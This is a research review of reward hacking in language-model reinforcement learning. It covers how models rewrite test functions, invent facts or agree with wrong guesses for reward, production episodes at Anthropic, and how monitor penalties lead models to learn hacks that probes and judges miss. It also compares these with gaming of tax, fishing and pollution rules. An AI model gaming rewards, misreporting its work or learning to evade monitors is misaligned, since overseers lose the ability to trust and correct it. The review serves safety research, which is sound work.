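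Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with its chain of thought turned off, on 992 programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each of the 400 training steps used 16 attempts at each of 16 problems. A program earned 3 points for passing all its tests and 0.5 for compiling. As in one of Deng and colleagues' loopholes, a program could define its own version of run_tests(), the test function named in the prompt. Some of the model's versions did nothing, some checked a few hardcoded answers, and others printed results without checking them. Wong and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones.

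A run counted as hacking if hacks came to outnumber correct programs or if correct programs almost disappeared. All ten unmonitored runs on the standard, hard set of problems met this definition, compared with six of ten on an easy set of the same size. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easy set. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the hard problems and 49% of the easy ones.

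With only twenty runs, the difference between ten runs with hacking in the hard group and six in the easy group is not decisive. If difficulty had no effect, the four clean runs would all fall in the easy group about 4% of the time. The 70-step delay is stronger evidence, since chance would produce one that long less than once in a thousand times. Part of the delay may come from defining the start of hacking as the point where hacks outnumber correct programs, which takes longer to reach when more programs are correct. But hack rates usually climb quickly at that stage, so the definition probably accounts for only a few of the 70 steps.

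The difference in rewards may explain why difficulty matters. When hacking broke out on the hard set, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. Assuming the failed programs at least compiled, an honest attempt earned about 1.55 points on average, while a successful hack earned 3.5. Honest attempts earn more on easier problems, so hacking has a smaller advantage there.

Wong and colleagues continued those ten runs to 800 steps to check whether the easy set had only postponed the hacking. The hack rates on test problems barely changed, both on average and in individual runs. By then, the model in each run had made more than 200,000 attempts, all with the test function's name in the prompt. A loophole can therefore stay open for a long time without its exploit becoming dominant, and an exploit that has already spread doesn't necessarily keep spreading. The recipe's falling learning rate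 may have contributed to this stability, since it makes late steps change the policy less than early ones.

Hacking doesn't always come late. In another of their environments, the same model wrote short biographies, and the reward gave double weight to the number of facts. The model soon began filling them with invented dates, places and awards. Hacking began so much earlier here that the researchers ran only 200 steps. On test prompts, the score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims that a checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%. With equal weights, this share rose to 49% instead. In a third environment, the model answered medical questions and could earn partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. It sometimes did this before any training. The hack rate doesn't stay flat for long when the model already uses an exploit or needs only a small change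 in its writing to start.

### Attempts that failed at first

A hack rate usually includes only successful exploits. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, also counted failed exploits and found a different curve. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on LeetCode problems with the same rewards and the same number of attempts per step as Wong and colleagues. The models had permission to rewrite the test function, but the prompt did not encourage it.

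From the first step, the models rewrote the test function in many of their attempts. Most of these attempts failed because the new tests still compared the program's output with an expected answer, and the program got it wrong. From about step 10, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they went back to rewriting the function, but now it only printed results, so no program could fail. This soon became the dominant behavior. Both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds.

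After 200 steps, Phi hacked in 99.9% of attempts on test problems and Llama in 78.9%. When the researchers removed access to the test function, Phi solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without access. For Llama, the figures were 1.9% and 6.8%.

Wu and Tang call the third phase a rebound, and suggest that the models learned something about what would pass from their honest attempts in the second phase. A simpler explanation is that the curve combines two exploits. Rewrites with real comparisons were common at first but rarely earned any reward, so training made them less likely. Rewrites that only print always earn the full reward, so they could grow from a very low rate throughout the first two phases. The total would then fall and rise again even if nothing learned in the second phase helped with hacking. Deciding between these explanations would require counting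 the print-only rewrites separately in the first 25 steps.

The researchers also tested what causes the rebound. When they switched to easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never rebounded, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still did. They then limited how many correct programs could influence the model in each step, trying limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to hacking. Only the amount of honest reinforcement changed, so this is good evidence that honest success holds hacking back.

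### Runs that lost the exploit and found it again

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute plotted hack rates step by step for four openly available models. They wanted to reproduce Anthropic's result that models which learn to hack in training can later misbehave in other ways. Their programming problems had the same three loopholes that Beigi and colleagues used.

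When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most runs. They learned faster when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weaker. In a separate test with six versions of the prompt, one model learned to hack with every version, and it learned soonest when the prompt encouraged hacking.

In another set of runs, the prompt contained no hints, but the models had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the loopholes. Two models from the Olmo family then learned to hack reliably, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, didn't learn to hack in any of their runs. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the hints, all four models learned to hack. So the GPT-OSS models could exploit the loopholes, but without hints they seem to have tried too rarely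 for training to reinforce it.

Hack rates did not always stay high after rising. In one run, the larger Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to almost nothing, and with further training the model learned to hack again, more robustly. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this and think it may just be a fault in the training process. A developer who evaluated the model during the collapse would have found little hacking and could have wrongly concluded that the problem had gone away.

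### Why hacking often comes late

Slow search better explains why some runs never produce hacking than why others produce it late. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, the model had used an exploit by step 40, and Wu and Tang's models were rewriting tests in the first step. The clearest cases of a failed search are the GPT-OSS runs without hints and two settings in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where a judge model gave a bonus for features such as self-praise or a particular format. A bonus for blessing phrases led to hacking on medical questions by step 68, but never on instruction-following tasks. The format bonus led to hacking on instruction-following tasks, but never on medical questions. The researchers suspect that the rewarded feature was too rare in the setting where it never spread.

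Slow growth can explain much of the delay when the exploit appears early. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, the hack rate rose from 25% to 40% in about 16 steps. Extrapolated back to step 40 from these two points, the constant-speed law gives a rate of about 0.15% and the square-root law gives about 2%. Either rate is plausible for an exploit that researchers could find in an example but that didn't yet affect the overall results. This check is rough because it rests on two points and both laws assume that the exploit eventually reaches every rollout. Still, steady growth could have produced the late rise without anything special happening around step 100.

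The explanation that hacking starts when honest gains run out has the best experimental support, because researchers changed how easily models could succeed honestly and the onset of hacking shifted. Easier problems delayed hacking for Wong and colleagues and prevented it in one of Wu and Tang's models, while limiting the influence of correct programs made it start earlier. These results don't show that every stall in honest performance causes hacking. In the run by Beigi and colleagues, the gold score peaked shortly before hacking became common, but this may have happened because partial solutions and hacks displaced honest programs, rather than because honest learning had stalled. The explanation also predicts that hacking will start early when the model can hardly solve the problems.

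Some exploits depend partly on the model learning a new skill. In the environment of Beigi and colleagues, models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters ended with hack rates of 8%, 48% and 65% on the same training budget. The study with the biased judge tested skill more directly. When asked, the model praised itself or used certain words at least 95% of the time, but it produced the required format in only 66% of attempts. Most exploits in that study spread quickly once they appeared, but the format exploit took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was small or large.

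Skill and search are hard to separate, though, because both explanations predict the same flat line. Skill alone also doesn't guarantee a high hack rate. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score for understanding its grader, 0.82, among the models Beigi and colleagues compared by size, family and type of training, but its hack rate was only 48%. They suspect that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

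### What the detector catches

Hacking can also seem late because the detector misses it at first. If a monitor catches a fixed share of hacks and wrongly flags a fixed share of honest attempts, the rate it reports is:

observed rate = true rate × share of hacks caught + (1 − true rate) × share of honest attempts flagged

The share of hacks a monitor catches can differ a lot between models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as a monitor, with a threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of honest successes. On one set of coding tasks, with the reasoning hidden, the monitor caught 86% of the hacks by GPT-OSS 20B but only 61% of those by models that had also been trained to have a particular character.

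Suppose two models both hack in half of their attempts. With these catch rates, the monitor would flag 44% of attempts by one and about 32% by the other. If a researcher defines onset as an observed rate of 25%, one model reaches it at a true rate of 27% and the other at 39%. Early in a run, most flags are false alarms. At a true rate of 0.1%, the monitor flags about 2% of attempts, and only about one flag in 25 is a real hack. The share of hacks caught can also change during a run as the model moves from one exploit to another, so a bend in the curve may reflect a change in how many hacks the monitor catches rather than how often the model hacks.

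In the study with the biased judge, the researchers knew which feature earned the bonus, so they could date the onset of hacking and compare it with the detectors' dates. To date it, they combined two signals, the size of the bonus and how common the feature was among high-scoring answers, and tried 12 pairs of thresholds. The detectors included an AI agent that could compare outputs from different parts of the run and a fixed monitor that judged each step separately.

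| Task and rewarded feature | Reference onset | Range across thresholds | Agent's date | Fixed monitor's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
| Medical, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | never |
| Medical, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | never |
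| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | never |

In most of these runs, the exploit spread so fast that the choice of threshold hardly affects the measured onset. The format exploit grew slowly, so its onset could be anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. The fixed monitor missed the exploit in all three medical runs, probably because a single kind or self-congratulatory answer doesn't look suspicious. The change is obvious only when compared with answers from early in training.

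Detecting hacks requires some information about the real task from outside the training loop. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that the training record alone can't show whether accepted answers are hacks. Suppose a grader accepts 900 of 1,000 programs. All 900 may be correct, or 300 may be hacks. If the grader's verdicts are the same in both cases, the model receives the same rewards and training produces the same record, so a monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm equally often in both. In practice, most monitors have more information than that. A judge model, for instance, may apply the rule that a program shouldn't replace its own tests.

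Even a gold evaluation can miss hacks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, includes three cases in which a coding agent used a shortcut that passed both the visible and held-out tests, because the tests didn't cover enough of the problem. A study that defined hacks as programs that pass the visible tests but fail the held-out ones would have missed all three. Old figures also change as detectors improve. Anthropic (2026) corrected a test score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more instances of cheating.

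### Reports from production

Companies rarely publish hack rates from the training of their commercial models, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several episodes. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards, and the company didn't detect this until late in training. Anthropic then began building tools to monitor what its models learn during reinforcement learning.

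In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had also been raising its score on a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training environments so that it wouldn't learn them again.

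By that spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to its environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to training only after fixing them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so some flawed environments had stayed in training longer than they should have.

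We can't tell from this how common hacking was in these runs. The 10% is a share of environments, not of attempts, and it includes environments that were broken in other ways. Suppose a tenth of the environments were hackable and the model attempted all environments equally often. The overall hack rate would be 0.1% if the model hacked in 1% of its attempts at the hackable environments, and 10% if it hacked in all of those attempts.

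The timing is just as uncertain. For Sonnet 3.7, we know when people noticed the hacking, but not when the model first tried it or when it became common. The three days lost on Mythos Preview depend on how quickly staff recognized the problem and which earlier checkpoints they had saved. Anthropic doesn't give the number of training steps. Companies also can't report hacking they haven't found.

Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that the model tampered with its own reward and carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in simulations. The experiment confirms that a model could learn to exploit the loopholes in these environments. But Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often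 hacking occurs in an ordinary production run.

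## What penalties do to gaming in institutions

When officials discover gaming, they usually try to punish it. The people caught can then stop, switch to a kind of gaming that nobody checks (displacement), or carry on less visibly (concealment). The number that triggered the penalty may improve in all three cases, so officials can't tell from that number alone whether the penalty worked.

Some British hospitals postponed patients' first consultations to shorten the official waiting time for operations. If the government had also recorded the wait for consultations and fined hospitals where it was long, a hospital might have seen patients sooner. But it might have freed the staff to do so by cutting follow-up care, or it might have kept postponing consultations and misreported the dates.

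| Hospital's response | Official wait for a consultation | Wait for follow-up care | Wait for a consultation according to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Falls | Unchanged | Falls |
| Displaces the delay | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Conceals the delay | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Researchers have to look at other parts of the work to find displacement, but to find concealment they need a second measure of the same conduct that the hospital can't influence. The remedy for displacement is to check more parts of the work, while concealment requires better checks on the same conduct.

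### Ecuadorian firms that found new costs

Companies in Ecuador pay tax on their profit, which is their reported revenue minus reported costs. In 2011 and 2012, the tax authority compared old tax returns with information from firms' customers, banks, credit card companies and customs records. It emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms that seemed to have reported too little revenue, and asked them to file corrected returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared what these firms reported before and after the notices.

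Most firms did nothing, and only 11% to 19% filed an amended return, depending on the round of notices. Some emails never arrived, but the authority also had little power to enforce its request, because it could prosecute a firm for not responding only if the notice had been delivered by hand. People who don't expect a penalty have no need to move their gaming elsewhere or hide it.

In two of the three rounds, the notice stated how much revenue the authority knew about. Firms that raised their reported revenue in these rounds raised it by 93 cents per dollar of the discrepancy, and more than a third of all amended returns matched the authority's figure exactly. In the round without a figure, firms added only 36 cents per dollar, apparently because they guessed that the authority knew less than it did.

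Across all three rounds, firms also added 96 cents of costs for every dollar of revenue they added. When the notice gave a figure, the tax base therefore hardly grew:

added taxable profit = 0.93 × (1 − 0.96) = 3.7 cents per dollar of discrepancy

If every firm in those two rounds had accepted the authority's figure and kept its reported costs the same, the country would have collected another $193 million in tax. About $23 million of that would have come from the firms that amended their returns. The notices actually brought in about $2 million.

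It seems unlikely that firms had simply forgotten some of their business and were now adding both its revenue and its costs. Of the notified firms, 28% had originally reported no revenue, and more than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000. The profit rate on the added business was also unrelated to the rate the firm had reported before, and the added costs tended to be hard to verify.

Some of the added costs may have been real, because a firm that hides profit has a reason to look small by leaving out genuine costs as well as revenue. The authority considers profit rates when it chooses whom to audit, and a profit of $100 looks more plausible on revenue of $1,000 than on revenue of $1 million. About a quarter of all returns reported lower costs than the authority could see in other records. Carrillo and colleagues conclude only that at least some of the added costs were probably fake.

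The study had no explicit control group, but firms that received no notice almost never amended old returns, so the notices very likely caused the changes. The study gives good evidence that firms shifted their misreporting from revenue, which the authority could check easily, to costs, which it could check only with a full audit. It can't measure concealment because nobody observed the firms' true profits. The notices concerned past years, so they could change what firms reported but not how they had done business.

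Later research makes the suspicion of fake costs more plausible. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) found that 5% of Ecuadorian firms use invoices from fake companies in a given year, and that these invoices make up 14% of those firms' purchases.

### Chilean fish vendors and the September ban

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September, when it reproduces. Inspectors judge compliance by what they find at the stalls, so a vendor can do well on inspections by selling less hake or by hiding it. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) tested several ways of enforcing the ban in a randomized trial.

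The trial covered 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between outdoor markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers assigned 83 circuits to inspections and varied how often inspectors came and whether they kept to a regular schedule. A vendor caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Some areas also received letters, flyers and posters with a request that consumers not buy hake in September.

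To find out what vendors really did, the researchers sent mystery shoppers to pose as customers and ask for hake, even when none was on display. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls during the month. Vendors didn't know they were being checked, and the researchers never told the government which vendors had sold hake.

Sales fell sharply everywhere during the month, including in the control markets. The table shows the additional fall in the share of stalls selling hake in any form, compared with markets that had neither inspections nor the campaign.

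| Comparison | Additional fall | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | 6 points | |
| Unpredictable schedule | 19 points | 3.6% |
| Two visits a week | 7 points | |
| One visit a week | 16 points | 28% |

The evidence that predictability matters is fairly strong. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak kept the number of visits per week the same and changed only how easily vendors could guess the day, and the unpredictable visits had about three times the effect of the predictable ones. They also say that frequent inspections backfired, but the difference between one and two visits a week could easily be due to chance.

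Inspections also led some vendors to conceal fresh hake. In circuits with inspections but no consumer campaign, the share of stalls openly selling it fell by 18 points more than in the control markets. When the researchers included hake that vendors hid or passed off as legal stock, the additional fall was only 13 points, and the data were compatible with no effect. Counting only open sales would therefore have exaggerated the program's effect.

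After inspections began, the mystery shoppers found no disguised hake in control markets more than ten kilometers from an inspected circuit. In inspected circuits, about 7% of vendors passed hake off as legal and about 3% hid it. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake there did one or the other. That share is high partly because vendors who had sold hake openly stopped selling it, which would raise the share even if no one else began disguising hake. But the difference from the distant control markets shows that some vendors responded to inspections by concealing their sales.

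Some vendors responded to the inspections by learning to conceal their sales, but inspections that vendors couldn't predict also reduced total sales. A rise in concealment therefore doesn't prove that a penalty has failed. To judge whether it has, someone has to count the hidden cases.

### What a vendor learns from an inspection

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which vendors learn from each visit. A vendor compares the expected profit from two ways of selling:

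open sale = gain − fine × chance of inspection

disguised sale = gain − cost of disguise − fine × chance of inspection × chance the disguise fails

Suppose a day's illegal sales bring in $10 and the fine is $200. A vendor can expect to profit from selling openly only if they think the chance of an inspection that day is below 5%. If a disguise costs $1 in lost business and fails in 30% of inspections, the vendor can expect to profit from disguised selling as long as they think that chance is below 15%.

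Each inspection discourages selling because it makes the vendor expect more inspections. But the vendor also learns what inspectors overlook, and this perverse learning makes a disguise less likely to fail. In the model's simulations, frequent inspections reduce sales faster than infrequent ones at first, then do worse for a while because vendors learn to disguise their sales sooner. In the long run, when vendors have little left to learn, frequent inspections do better again.

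The same figures show that unpredictable inspections work only if there are enough of them to make the risk matter everywhere. Suppose a vendor who has mastered the disguise sells in two markets, and the inspectors have enough staff for a 40% chance of a visit in one market or 20% in each. If they always go to the same market, the vendor stops selling there and carries on in the other. If they divide their visits, the risk is above 15% in both markets and the vendor stops altogether. With half the staff, however, dividing the visits gives a 10% chance in each market and the vendor keeps selling in both, so the inspectors would do better to concentrate on one.

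Some evidence suggests that vendors did move their sales in this way. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to sell hake in markets and on weekdays that had not been inspected earlier, and less likely to disguise it there. We would expect this if displacement and concealment are substitutes, since a vendor who can sell openly elsewhere has no need to hide the fish. But inspectors chose which markets to visit within a circuit, partly for practical reasons, so those markets may have differed in other ways. The trial therefore gives much stronger evidence about concealment than about displacement.

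It also provides little information about quantities. A mystery shopper could find out whether a stall sold hake, but asking how much it sold would have aroused suspicion. A vendor who cut sales from fifty fish to five would still count as selling.

The consumer campaign reduced hake sales by about 13 points, roughly as much as inspections did on average, though this estimate is also imprecise. In markets with only the campaign, the mystery shoppers found no disguised hake. The campaign worked by reducing demand, which gave vendors less reason to sell hake and no new reason to hide it. The government expanded the campaign the next year.

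### Auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking and analyzing all the samples, so some auditors presumably reported readings they had never taken.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the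 auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also back-checked plants under the normal system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The table shows the share of readings for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Audit system | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
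|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The reform cut this by roughly 80%, to about 5%. As the table shows, the reform didn't end false reporting, since auditors still recorded suspiciously many plants just under the limit.

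Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed system. So the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the reform.

Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey taken about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

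The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little by reporting honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit.

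The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the control group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, because these plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were also very high.

The engineers measured the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, so the study can identify concealment in the audit reports directly. It provides less evidence about displacement by the plants. Air pollution didn't rise as water pollution fell, and the volume of wastewater didn't change, so the plants don't seem to have made the most obvious substitutions. But they could have shifted to pollutants that nobody measured.

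### What separated the failures from the success

The evidence is strongest for predictability, because the Chilean trial varied it at random. In Gujarat, auditors still arranged their visits with the plants in advance, so a plant could run more cleanly on the day of the audit. But the back-checks, which tested the auditors, came without warning. Unannounced checks seem most useful when they target whoever produces the number, since the false readings came from the auditors.

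Where penalties failed, people also had another way to avoid them. The Ecuadorian authority could check revenue but not costs, and vendors in Chile who were inspected on a predictable schedule could sell in another market. In Gujarat, the auditors and back-checkers covered the same list of water and air pollutants, which left less room to improve one reading by falsifying another. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal suggest that governments might allow firms to deduct only costs that are easy to verify. This would close the gap they found in Ecuador, but firms would lose deductions for real costs that are hard to document, and the study didn't test the idea.

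In Gujarat's normal system, an auditor with a reputation for leniency attracted more clients, and the reform removed this incentive. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial can't separate their effects or show whether changing who paid the auditors was the decisive step. The researchers expected each measure to be weak alone. An auditor on a higher fee could keep the money if nobody checked the readings, and a back-checked auditor would still want to please a plant that could hire someone else next year.

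The accuracy bonus came later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants had been declining, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Making inspectors independent of the people they inspect is not enough, however. Chile's inspectors worked for the government, and their predictable visits still had little measurable effect.

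Both trials were also short compared with the years over which institutional measures decay. The Chilean trial lasted a month. In Gujarat, the reform held up for two years, but Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite an earlier program in India that punished nurses for missing work. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect.

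## What penalties do to reward hacking

In AI training, a penalty for reward hacking usually relies on a monitor, which is a classifier or second model that flags suspected hacks. The training program then subtracts reward for what the monitor flags. A model can lose less reward by hacking less or by hacking in ways the monitor doesn't flag, and the penalty encourages both.

The advantage formula shows how this happens. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, a program earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling, and normally lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. Suppose the model makes four attempts at one problem: an honest program that works, an honest program that compiles but fails, a hack that the monitor flags, and a hack that it misses. The table gives each attempt's advantage without a monitor, with a penalty, and with screening, which drops flagged attempts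 from training instead of penalizing them.

| Attempt | No monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, works | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Honest, fails | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| Hack, flagged | +0.58 | −1.00 | dropped |
| Hack, missed | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 |

With the penalty, training discourages the flagged hack as strongly as an honest failure. But it also encourages the missed hack almost twice as strongly as it did without a monitor, because the group's average reward is now lower.

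A penalty can reduce hacking, which researchers can confirm only with a gold evaluation. It can also lead to undetected hacking, where the gold evaluation finds hacks that the monitor misses. If the model writes out its reasoning, the penalty can also lead to undisclosed hacking, where the chain of thought contains no mention of the hack. An undisclosed hack may still be easy to detect from the code.

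### When hacking pays despite the penalty

Suppose a monitor makes random errors and is right with probability a, both about hacks and about honest attempts. If a share s of honest attempts succeed and the rest at least compile, the average rewards are:

hack = 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

When hacking broke out in the runs by Wong and colleagues, about 35% of honest attempts succeeded. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3.5 − 2.7, or 0.80 points on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.30, or 1.25. Training therefore favors honest attempts even after subtracting the 0.30-point average penalty from false alarms.

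The two rewards are equal when:

break-even accuracy = 1 − s/2

If 35% of honest attempts succeed, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5% of the time to give them an advantage. If only 20% succeed, the break-even accuracy rises to 90%, and the monitor in the example no longer gives honest attempts any advantage. At 49%, the model's initial success rate on the easy problems, it falls to 75.5%. This may be one reason why easier problems reduced hacking in the monitored runs as well as the unmonitored ones.

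These averages don't show what happens on the hardest problems. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, and if the model never solves a problem, the break-even accuracy is 100%. With the 90% monitor, a hack on such a problem earns 0.8 points and an honest attempt only 0.2. An exploit could therefore keep spreading on these problems even when honest attempts earn more on average.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the accuracy of the monitor. If a flag deducts only 1.5 points, a hack still earns 2 points when a perfect monitor flags every one, while an honest attempt earns 1.55. Wong and colleagues tried a penalty of this size with their real monitors, and it didn't suppress hacking at all. Evading the monitor was unnecessary because a flagged hack still earned more than an honest attempt.

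### Two kinds of monitor

Wong and colleagues used two main kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model being trained. They trained the probe on examples of deception unrelated to the coding problems. The other was a judge, a larger language model that scored each response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. The judge's instructions described hacking in general terms but didn't mention the loophole.

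Before training, the researchers tested each monitor on a fixed set of honest and hacked responses. We can use the results in the reward calculation, again assuming that 35% of honest attempts succeed and that a flag subtracts 3 points.

| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
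| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Judge (Qwen3 235B) | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Judge (Kimi K2.5) | 87% | 5% | 0.89 | 1.41 |

With the probe, hacking earned more reward than honest work from the beginning. With the Qwen judge, which the researchers used in most experiments, hacking and honest work earned about the same reward. The judge classified 86% of the test responses correctly, above the break-even accuracy of 82.5%, but most of its mistakes were missed hacks, which make hacking more rewarding.

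So it isn't surprising that simple penalties failed. Most runs still ended in hacking, whichever monitor was used. Once the loophole was gone, models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, but far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. Models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than the original.

The failure doesn't by itself show that the models learned to evade detection, since the penalty may just have been too small given how many hacks the monitors caught. Testing for evasion requires checking whether the monitors got worse at catching hacks during training.

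### Monitors that became less accurate

In the first three runs with the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The researchers then gave the same responses to three other judges that had played no part in the training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The hacks that survived training against one judge were also harder for the other judges to detect. These estimates come from only three runs and are imprecise, but they suggest that a developer can't fix the problem by checking the finished model with a different judge.

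To separate evasion from ordinary inaccuracy, Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that the monitors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. A model can't learn to evade these monitors because their errors follow no pattern. The 90% and 70% monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training, and the resulting models were at least as good at the real task.

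The result for the 70%-accurate monitor is surprising, because hacking earns more reward than honest work under such a monitor. It probably reflects how much worse the real monitors became, rather than any strength of the 70%-accurate one.

Patterns in a monitor's errors matter because training can favor the hacks it misses. Suppose there are two kinds of hacks, and a monitor always flags the first kind and never the second. If 90% of the hacks in the test set are the first kind, the monitor catches 90% of hacks before training. But the second kind always earns the full 3.5 points, so training makes it more common until it accounts for nearly all the hacks, and the monitor then catches almost none. If the errors are random instead, every hack has the same 90% chance of being flagged, so neither kind has an advantage. Unpredictable inspections worked better than predictable ones in the Chilean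 fish markets for a similar reason.

Wong and colleagues used the probe to score the same responses twice, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. A lower score for the trained model means that training changed the activations so that the probe was less likely to flag the same text. In all the runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe would have missed even with the original activations. The activations shifted only after hacking had become dominant, so checking only the finished model would not have shown this order of events.

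The researchers considered the monitors about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to choosing a monitor for training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen as the monitor. Letting the monitor reason before giving its score helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

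A penalty worked best when the probe had already been trained on examples of the hacks it needed to detect. The researchers trained a new probe on responses from three of their unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the data in the same order and penalized whatever the new probe flagged. None of the three ended in hacking, and the activations didn't shift, which is good evidence that a penalty can simply reduce hacking. The same probe also suppressed hacking in runs with the data in a different order, but there the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. Few developers could afford to do a large training run twice in order to use this method.

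### A stronger penalty

If a penalty is too weak, raising it can make honest work more rewarding than hacking. With the original probe, doubling the penalty for a flag to 6 points brings the average reward to 0.44 for a hack and 0.97 for an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues found that stronger penalties suppressed more hacking.

They measured the penalty's strength by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps, before hacking became common. Across their experiments, a higher ratio went with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65). Since there were few hacks to flag at that stage, the ratio mostly reflects how heavily the monitor penalized honest attempts. The settings that reduced hacking most were often those with many false alarms.

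Strong penalties also made the probe's scores less reliable, though the correlation between the ratio and the shift in activations was weak (magnitude 0.24). One reason strong penalties have this effect is that when a flag subtracts 6 points and a correct program adds 3, avoiding a flag is worth twice as much as solving the problem.

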